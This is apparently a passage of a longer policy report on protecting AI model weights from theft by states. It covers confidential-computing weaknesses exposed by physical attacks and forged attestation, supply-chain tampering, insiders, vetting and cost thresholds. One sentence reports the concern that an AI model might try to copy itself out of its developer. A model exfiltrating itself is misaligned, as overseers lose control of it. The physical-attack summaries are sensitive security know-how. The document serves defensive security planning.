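The draft's measures against altered equipment interrupt different parts of this operation:

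- Staff physically inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. They also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work.
- AI chips reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker controls the rest of the server.
- Encrypted connections between chips make intercepted traffic unreadable.
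- Any link between two sites passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers. An attacker who alters one delivery still faces the other device.
- Metal enclosures around the racks weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, which means reducing their power by a factor of 10 billion.

The enclosures are the most direct defense against implants like the NSA's radio transceivers, because a receiver outside would pick up almost nothing. The inspections are less reliable, since tests on a sample can miss one altered server. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture could add a back door that bypasses every other protection.

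### Confidential computing and its gap

Companies can encrypt weights in storage or in transit, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects them during this stage. The processor creates an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operating system never has. Before sending anything secret, the owner of the weights can require attestation, a signed report from the hardware about what software it has loaded. The owner can trace the signature to the manufacturer to check that the hardware is genuine.

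NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that it covers model weights, users' prompts and the model's answers. The data stays protected in the main processor, in GPU memory and on the connections between the chips. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection for a full rack of its newer Rubin chips. An intruder who takes over a server's operating system should therefore find only encrypted weights. This is a strong defence against remote hacking and against an implant that works only through the server's ordinary software.

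The protection is weaker against someone who can open the server. Thiergart and colleagues write that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is slightly too strong. Nertney and Mandakolathur say their company's design covers "basic physical attacks", such as a device that taps the connection to the GPU, but not "sophisticated physical attacks". However, the design depends on the main processor's maker, Intel or AMD, to protect the server's main memory. In 2025 researchers defeated that protection in three separate attacks, all of which required physical access:

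| Attack | Cost of the equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Extracted sensitive data from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key that an Intel server uses for attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Extracted attestation keys from newer, fully updated Intel servers, and a signing key from a protected area on an AMD server |

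Three attacks that had seemed to need a specialised laboratory turned out to be within a hobbyist's budget. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* described WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. In *TEE.fail*, which presents the third attack, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) noted that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000.

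Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running programs with no protection. A developer might release the key to its weights only to machines that pass attestation. If an attacker can forge the result, the developer may send the key to an unprotected machine. The danger is greatest for a developer that runs its models on other companies' hardware.

Intel did not dispute the findings. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that it considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. In an earlier statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, it said it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public register of security flaws. It added that a feature of its newer processors could provide more protection against Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

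A full solution requires new hardware, which Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, called unrealistic to wait for. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a server sign a certificate for its unique processor number, so that a remote user can check who controls the machine. The check added about five milliseconds in tests. It would stop someone from passing off a server in his own workshop as one in a guarded data centre. Sakurai explicitly excludes hardware compromised in the supply chain and attackers who reach the organisation's own machines, so the check would not stop interdiction.

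The researchers at KU Leuven suggested that an attacker might get physical access to a server through data centre maintenance staff or through state surveillance of the kind Snowden revealed. They also said that the attack leaves no trace. Confidential computing therefore leaves a gap where intelligence services' methods are strongest, and a victim would struggle to record the theft.

The low prices make such an attack on a major AI developer look easier than it would be, because they cover the equipment but not the cost of getting it into a guarded building or onto a delivery route. The three attacks also targeted the main processor's memory, while the weights of a running model are mostly in GPU memory. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that control their own isolation without relying on the main processor, and that resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted. They list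 as an open question whether such chips will be available in time.

### Offices and staff devices

Developers could reduce close-access risks by moving their engineers to remote data centres, but Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to persuade the engineers to go. Offices, hotels and laptops will therefore remain within reach of teams like the GRU's.

A laptop with the weights on it would be the most valuable thing a close-access team could find. In May 2025 Thiergart said that AI companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers' computers, though she expected them to move the weights into data centres. An officer alone with an unlocked laptop could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Disk encryption would make this harder, and keeping weights off staff devices would prevent it.

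If a laptop holds no weights, the team might still get passwords, messages, research notes or a recording of a conversation. To steal weights with a password, the attackers need an account with the right permissions and a network that accepts their login, and then they have to move the data out. Requiring a second proof of identity would block many such logins. If the network has no outside connection, attackers abroad can't log in with a stolen password.

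Thiergart and colleagues would let a company extend its isolated network to offices in cities such as San Francisco if the offices follow the same physical rules as the data centres. The rules come from ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where officials handle highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous soundproofed barrier, and the rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding keeps radio signals inside, and separate power equipment prevents outsiders from learning anything from the electricity supply. People enter through two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee.

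Staff can't use wireless devices, cameras or microphones in these rooms. The antenna in the GRU's Citroën would have had no Wi-Fi signal to capture, and the rooms' shielding would have weakened a radio beam like the one that powered the bug in the Great Seal. But the rules don't protect a researcher who discusses work at a conference or logs in from a hotel, as the Canadian sports official did in Lausanne.

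Under the draft, a company's own security chief would certify the rooms, whereas US intelligence facilities need government accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

### Recruited and placed employees

What an employee can provide depends on the job. A researcher may know valuable ideas but have no access to the weights, while a maintenance technician may be able to open the servers without understanding the models. The few people who manage the weights could give an attacker the weights themselves, so an intelligence service would gain most by recruiting one of them.

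A person can also get around limits on network traffic by carrying the weights out. A terabyte of weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Carrying the card out of a building in 20 minutes is equivalent to sending the data at almost 7 gigabits per second, although filling the card at 100 megabytes per second would first take nearly three hours.

The insider would therefore need a machine that can reach the weights, a port that accepts the card, and enough time unobserved. The measures Thiergart and colleagues describe make all three harder to get. Only tested and signed code can run inside an enclave, so staff may not freely write and run programs there. Two authorised people must approve critical operations on the weights. Only staff with the highest internal clearance may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

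A company can strengthen the two-person rule by rotating the pairs. Suppose 20 people manage the weights and a foreign service has recruited two of them. If one person could work alone, a recruit would be on duty in one session out of ten, or 20 times in a year with 200 sessions. If the company picks pairs at random, both recruits would be on duty together in one session out of 190, or about once a year. A service with only one recruit would never get an unsupervised session, unless the other person was careless or easy to trick. The rule makes theft much harder, but a patient service with two recruits might still succeed.

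None of these controls prevents an employee from explaining an idea to an outsider. Governments deal with this by compartmentalising information, so that each person learns only what the job requires. Thiergart argued that the strict compartments used in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. If researchers keep sharing their work freely, more people will be able to leak it, and companies will have to rely more on vetting.

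### Can private companies vet their own staff?

The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All employees complete a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. For the two highest levels, it also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

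Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth must also give notice of travel. These rules might have helped GE Aviation. If David Zheng had been required to report his invitation to Nanjing, the company could have asked him about it, or investigated a clear breach if he stayed silent. The rules would do less against a trained spy who knows what not to report.

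Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". They leave open whether it can be good enough for SL5 or whether developers need the government's help, perhaps through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. Monitoring staff after hiring may also be difficult in states with strict privacy laws, including California, where many AI companies have offices.

Using the existing clearance system would create other problems. Thiergart considered it too slow for the industry. She also said that many technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and that some of them may be impossible to replace. A clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty either, since John Walker and Ana Montes both spied while holding one.

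The government could help more by sharing what it knows about foreign intelligence services, since such information exposed both Montes and John Vassall. To get similar warnings, a company needs a government agency willing to share them and employees authorized to receive them.

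## How much protection AI developers should buy against these routes

Government warnings cost a developer very little, but shielded rooms, chip inspections and repeated vetting are expensive and defend against operations that almost nobody records. A developer could follow the incident data, plan for a fixed description of the attacker, start early only on the measures that take years, or leave the hardest cases to the government. Each approach has a serious argument behind it, and the resulting budgets would be very different.

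### Fixing common weaknesses first

Most recorded intrusions begin with a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee, and spies use the same openings when they can. A developer that builds a shielded room while an administrator's account still lacks two-factor authentication has protected a route that attackers don't need. Developers can also see how well ordinary defences work, because criminals test them every day.

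RAND largely supported this order. Its SL2 benchmark is mainly industry best practice, applied everywhere. It recommended that organisations get one level's controls working well before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply with each level. Many of its experts independently stressed sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its systems.

Some basic measures, such as keeping weights off laptops, also block the rarer routes. If few people can read the weights, an intelligence service has few people worth recruiting.

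A developer can use incident data to decide what to fix first, but not to decide how much protection is enough. The SL2 benchmark leaves out insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company that waits for recorded cases before adding more protection may wait for decades.

### A design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, also has too few past attacks to rely on counting them. Instead, it tells plant owners which attacker to prepare for, using what it calls a design-basis threat. The NRC glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines this as a description of "the type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary". The NRC has had such threats in its regulations since 1979 and says owners must be able to defend against that adversary with "high assurance".

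NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the regulation that revised them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, shows how the agency sets one:

1. NRC staff regularly review potential attackers' capabilities with intelligence and law enforcement agencies.
2. The commissioners put the attacker's general characteristics into a public regulation, after inviting comments. The 2007 revision drew 919.
3. Staff put details such as specific weapons into secret documents. They can update these without a new regulation if the changes stay within the public text.
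4. Each owner writes plans for its own site, and the NRC reviews and approves them.

Congress also gave the NRC 12 factors to consider, including attackers with help from several employees and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant. The current text in the online Code of Federal Regulations lists an internal threat and a cyber attack alongside vehicle bombs.

Deciding which attacker to plan for involves judgement. Some commenters wanted nuclear plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number on 11 September. The NRC replied that one official report had treated the attacks as four separate hijackings, while the FBI had treated them as one act by four teams. It carried out a statistical analysis and kept its chosen number secret. It also left out attacks from the air, because it thought airports and airlines could prevent them better. The threat that plants must prepare for therefore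 reflects what the NRC thinks an owner can reasonably handle, as well as what an attacker might do.

The NRC then tests the plans with mock attacks. Inspectors use earlier reports and table-top drills to find weak points, then design commando-style raids to exploit them, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. A specially trained team plays the attackers, and advisers from the US military's Special Operations Command help to judge both sides. Plants know the date in advance, partly so that a second shift of guards can protect the site during the exercise. The NRC tested each plant about once every eight years before 2001 and now does so every three. Congress made testing at least every three years a legal requirement in 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

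The tests exposed failures that the approved plans had not. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and guards at 27 of them could not stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman, who follows nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year.

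Nuclear plant owners have an interest in easier tests. In April 2026 the NRC's secretary told staff in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) that after the current three-year cycle the agency would switch to observing one exercise that each plant runs itself. Lyman argues that this lets plants tilt the test in their own favour. The NRC (2026) wrote that it would keep the power to review and approve the scenarios. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (NRC, 2026), a broader proposal to loosen security and drug-testing rules, estimated savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, almost all of it for the industry. An AI developer that designed its own mock attacks would have the same interest in making them easy to pass.

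The nuclear model also does not fully cover foreign states, the attackers who matter most here. Under NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), an applicant for a reactor licence need not protect the plant against "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC bases the design basis threat on the tactics of terrorist groups. Plant owners therefore do not plan for everything a capable state could do, and an AI developer that copied their level of protection would leave foreign intelligence services out of its planning.

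The method is still useful. A threat description for model weights might include a team using commercially available equipment near the offices, one recruited employee in any job, and one altered delivery a year, but exclude an armed assault. Testers could then try each included attack, and the developer would know which attackers it had decided not to stop.

### Starting the slow measures now

A developer may not yet have a model that a state would want badly enough to justify SL5, but it could have one before it can finish a suitable building. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants companies to start on buildings, hardware and vetting now and decide on the rest later. Thiergart and colleagues describe its aim as making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and letting a company switch to it within six months of deciding to. Chip security features also take years to develop, and a customer who asks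 for one after the maker has fixed the design is too late.

Preparing can be cheaper than buying full protection now or waiting unprepared, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose full protection costs $2 billion, including $200 million for the slow parts. A developer has a 20 per cent chance of needing it. If it needs protection and hasn't prepared, it goes three years unprotected, with expected losses of $3 billion.

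- Buying everything now costs $2 billion.
- Buying the slow parts now and the rest only if needed costs $200 million plus 20 per cent of $1.8 billion, or $560 million on average.
- Doing nothing until the need arises costs 20 per cent of $5 billion, or $1 billion on average.

With these figures, preparing is cheaper than waiting if the chance of needing the protection exceeds about 6 per cent.

RAND similarly advised companies that must climb several security levels within a few years to identify the measures that can't be hurried and begin them while still working on the lower levels. These preparations might be useful even if no spy ever targets the company. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as another kind of insider, and they expect defences against states to cover much of that risk.

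The calculation assumes that nothing irreversible happens before the company moves to stronger protection. But a company that tightens its hiring in 2028 will still employ people it hired in 2025, and an altered network switch that it installed last year will still be in the rack. Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency. Staff vetting and equipment checks therefore can't wait for a decision about SL5, at least for the people and machines that will later handle the weights.

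Somebody must also decide to switch. A company in a close race would have to accept slower research just when its newest model was most valuable. It could keep postponing the switch unless it had committed in advance to a clear trigger, such as a particular result in a test of the model's abilities.

### When only a state can stop a state

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. Several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches, despite having far more experience of foreign spies than any AI company. If they can't keep their secrets, a company with a few thousand employees and a product open to the public probably can't either.

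One conclusion is that the government should build the secure facilities that companies cannot. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a US programme that would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. The pilot sites would run trained models but not train large new ones, and could take in a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale data centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help operate them.

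Nevo would also have the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack important AI systems every quarter in realistic exercises, using break-ins and deception as well as hacking. These exercises would extend the NRC's mock attacks to the methods states use. He wants the government to map the routes AI hardware travels and find where someone could tamper with it. A private buyer would struggle to do that because it sees only its own deliveries.

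If a government helps protect the weights, its agencies would gain access to them or influence over them, which is a drawback for anyone who distrusts that government. RAND's warning about countries whose services operate at home also applies here, because guards from a company's own government do not protect its data centre against that government.

The more radical conclusion is that a company should not build a model it cannot protect if the model's theft would be catastrophic. This is sound if the loss is large enough. If protection leaves a 10 per cent chance of theft and the theft would do $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, more than most models could plausibly earn. But a company that holds back can't stop a less careful rival from building the same model, so the argument is a much better case for common rules than for restraint by one developer.

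Stopping a top-priority operation is impossible, but weaker protection is still useful because even the most capable states can mount only a handful of such operations. A state has to give up some other top target to attack a developer that reaches SL4.

### Where a 4 per cent threshold falls

A simple calculation helps to compare these arguments. A measure is worth buying if it prevents more expected loss than it costs:

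chance of loss × share of the chance that the measure removes × size of loss > cost

Suppose a measure costs $200 million and halves the chance of a $10 billion loss. It pays if that chance, without the measure, is more than

$200 million / (0.5 × $10 billion) = 4 per cent

The 4 per cent chance covers the measure's whole useful life. If the measure lasts five years, the chance is about 0.8 per cent a year.

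Estimating the chance of loss through a person, a nearby device or altered equipment means multiplying three guesses. The table gives three sets of invented but defensible figures for a leading developer over five years.

| | Sceptic | Middle | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state makes a serious attempt on the weights | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| It uses one of these routes | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| It succeeds | 20% | 40% | 60% |
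| Chance of loss | 0.4% | 6% | 32% |
| Value of halving a $10 billion loss | $20 million | $300 million | $1.6 billion |

The 4 per cent threshold falls between the sceptic's estimate and the middle one, and the public record can't settle which estimate is right. If five leading developers had each gone three years without a recorded theft of this kind, that would be reasonably consistent with an annual rate of up to 18 per cent, even if every theft left a record. That is well above the worried estimate of about 7.5 per cent a year.

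Other evidence suggests that the sceptic's 20 per cent in the first row is low. China's Ministry of State Security spent a year cultivating an engineer at GE Aviation, in a case where the trial judge put the intended loss at about $50 million. A state that does this for jet engine parts would presumably try for a model worth 200 times as much. The figure in the second row is harder to judge because it depends on the developer's remote defences, and it should be higher where those defences are better.

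The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If a theft did no harm beyond giving the thief what the developer had spent on training, a $200 million measure could never be justified for a model that cost $200 million to train. The table shows how high the chance of loss must be for a measure that halves it to pay for itself.

| Cost of the measure | $1 billion loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
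|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| $200 million | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | Never | Never | 40% |

Cheap measures are worth their cost even on the sceptic's figures if the loss is $10 billion. These might include keeping weights off laptops, asking staff to report foreign contacts and requiring two people for sensitive operations. A $20 billion secure data centre is worth building only for models whose theft would be a national disaster, although its security benefit should be weighed against only the extra cost over an ordinary data centre of the same size.

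The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Nevo points out that companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised AI system. If a developer would lose $2 billion of the $10 billion and the public the rest, the developer's own threshold rises from 4 to 20 per cent. On the middle estimate of 6 per cent, the measure is worth buying for society but not for the company. Competition makes this worse, because a company falls behind if it pays for security and its rivals do not.

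RAND's researchers set its security levels without weighing how often anyone would attempt an attack or how much a measure costs. They placed each measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it prevents, meaning that an attempt would have more than about a 20 per cent chance of success. The levels therefore indicate what it takes to stop an attacker, and RAND wrote that they do not imply which level a company needs.

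### What expert disagreement does to the threshold

The assumption that a measure halves the risk is at least as doubtful as the estimate of the risk. RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued only over details of SL3. They disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against every attacker to the belief that nothing is enough.

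Spending beyond SL3 is unnecessary if SL3 already stops everyone, and useless against a leading state if nothing can stop one. Expensive protection is therefore worth buying only if the truth lies between these extremes. Suppose a developer gives each extreme a 25 per cent chance of being right and thinks that otherwise the measure halves the risk. On average, the measure then removes a quarter of the risk, and the threshold rises from 4 to 8 per cent.

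The experts also agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which contribute most to security. This makes it hard for anyone with a limited budget to decide what to leave out. Some said the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave a system, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

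They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. But attacks such as Battering RAM, which require physical access to the hardware, suggest that it protects better against remote hackers than against a recruited technician.

### Closing one route at a time

RAND warned that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another. The break-even calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a state tries three independent routes to the weights, with a 40 per cent chance of success by hacking, 40 per cent through people and 20 per cent through physical access or altered equipment. The chance that at least one works is

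1 − (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 71 per cent

If a very good programme against hacking cuts a determined state's chance of success by that route to 5 per cent, the state still has a 54 per cent chance of succeeding overall.

If the developer spends its $200 million on halving the risk from recruited staff, from 40 to 20 per cent, and leaves the other routes alone, the total falls only from 71 to 62 per cent. That is a reduction of about a seventh, and the overall threshold rises from 4 to about 15 per cent. If the developer has already cut the other two routes to 5 per cent each, the same measure reduces the total from 46 to 28 per cent, and the threshold falls to about 5 per cent.

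Protection against spies and altered equipment is therefore worth more to a company that has already fixed its ordinary weaknesses. This supports fixing common weaknesses first but not stopping there, because once the remote route is nearly closed, the other routes account for most of the remaining risk. A state that learns which route is weakest will do better than these figures suggest, because it can put all its effort there.

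### The costs of vetting and secrecy

Many of the measures that experts disagreed about have no purchase price. RAND found that the most controversial parts of SL4 and SL5 were those that would harm a company's productivity, collaboration and culture. If a hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, and strict compartments reduce their output by 10 per cent, the loss over five years is worth $500 million. That is more than twice the price of the measure in the earlier calculation, and adding this loss to that price raises the threshold from 4 to 14 per cent.

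Limiting access can be cheaper than investigating people. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees with full access to the weights. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. With ten such employees it would be about 82 per cent. Reaching 82 per cent with 50 employees would require 99.6 per cent confidence in each, which no background check could provide.

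A 2 per cent chance of betrayal is probably much too high for an ordinary employee. Katherine Herbig found 173 American spies in about 60 years of records, while several million Americans hold security clearances at any one time. Even if 99 in 100 spies had escaped notice, well under 1 per cent of clearance holders would have been spies. But few clearance holders can hand over something worth billions, and Nevo's figure accounts for the bribery and extortion that those who can would face.

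Vetting also produces false alarms. Suppose four people in a company of 2,000 are spies, and its checks flag half of the spies and 1 per cent of everyone else. The checks would flag two spies and about 20 innocent people. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about ten innocent employees for every spy it removed, and two spies would still be on the staff.

Foreign-born employees would probably bear most of this burden. Among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States, according to the research group MacroPolo. A company that refused to employ people with Chinese connections would lose many of its best candidates, and some would go to work for competitors in China.

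Suspicion has harmed innocent scientists. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 over his links with China, and dropped the case a year later. Rules that apply to everyone in a sensitive job, such as a requirement to report foreign contacts, do less damage than rules based on birthplace, and they also cover recruits born in the United States.

Nevo suggests that better screening may require changes to employment law, and cites the NRC's rules as a precedent. Most nuclear plants are private employers, but federal regulations require them to check that staff are trustworthy and to test them for drugs. If the same rules applied to every AI developer, none would lose recruits to a rival with looser rules, though they could still lose them to other industries.

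Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny harder. Independent researchers who study AI models for dangerous behaviour and flaws can do less if a developer keeps every detail of its training secret. Developers can reduce this problem by strictly protecting the weights and a few valuable techniques while still publishing safety results. RAND made a similar point about a developer's own staff. Many need to use a model but not to copy it, so a restricted software interface lets them keep working while few people have full access.

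### What developers and governments have promised

Nevo's review of company policies in 2025 found large gaps. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 covers neither criminal syndicates nor insiders. Nevo wrote that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard for its most capable models aimed to stop criminal groups and ordinary insiders, but excluded sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state. Companies revise these policies often, so they may have changed since.

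Company staff have taken part in more ambitious planning. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 draft, but note that those they thank do not necessarily endorse it. Taking part in a working group does not commit either company to building anything.

Governments had asked for relatively little by the end of 2025. A 2025 California law required the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, but did not specify which attackers they must be able to stop. The European Union's voluntary code of practice went slightly further by asking developers to name the attackers their security was meant to stop, including insiders. In the United States, the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed defence, homeland security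 and intelligence agencies to work with developers against hackers and insider threats, but set no required level of protection.

It costs a developer almost nothing to say which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and doing so would help with every approach discussed here. If a company said that its defences cover a bribed technician but not an altered chip, for example, customers would know what risk remains. The government would also know where its own responsibility has to begin, as it does for attacks by a foreign state under the nuclear rule of 1967.
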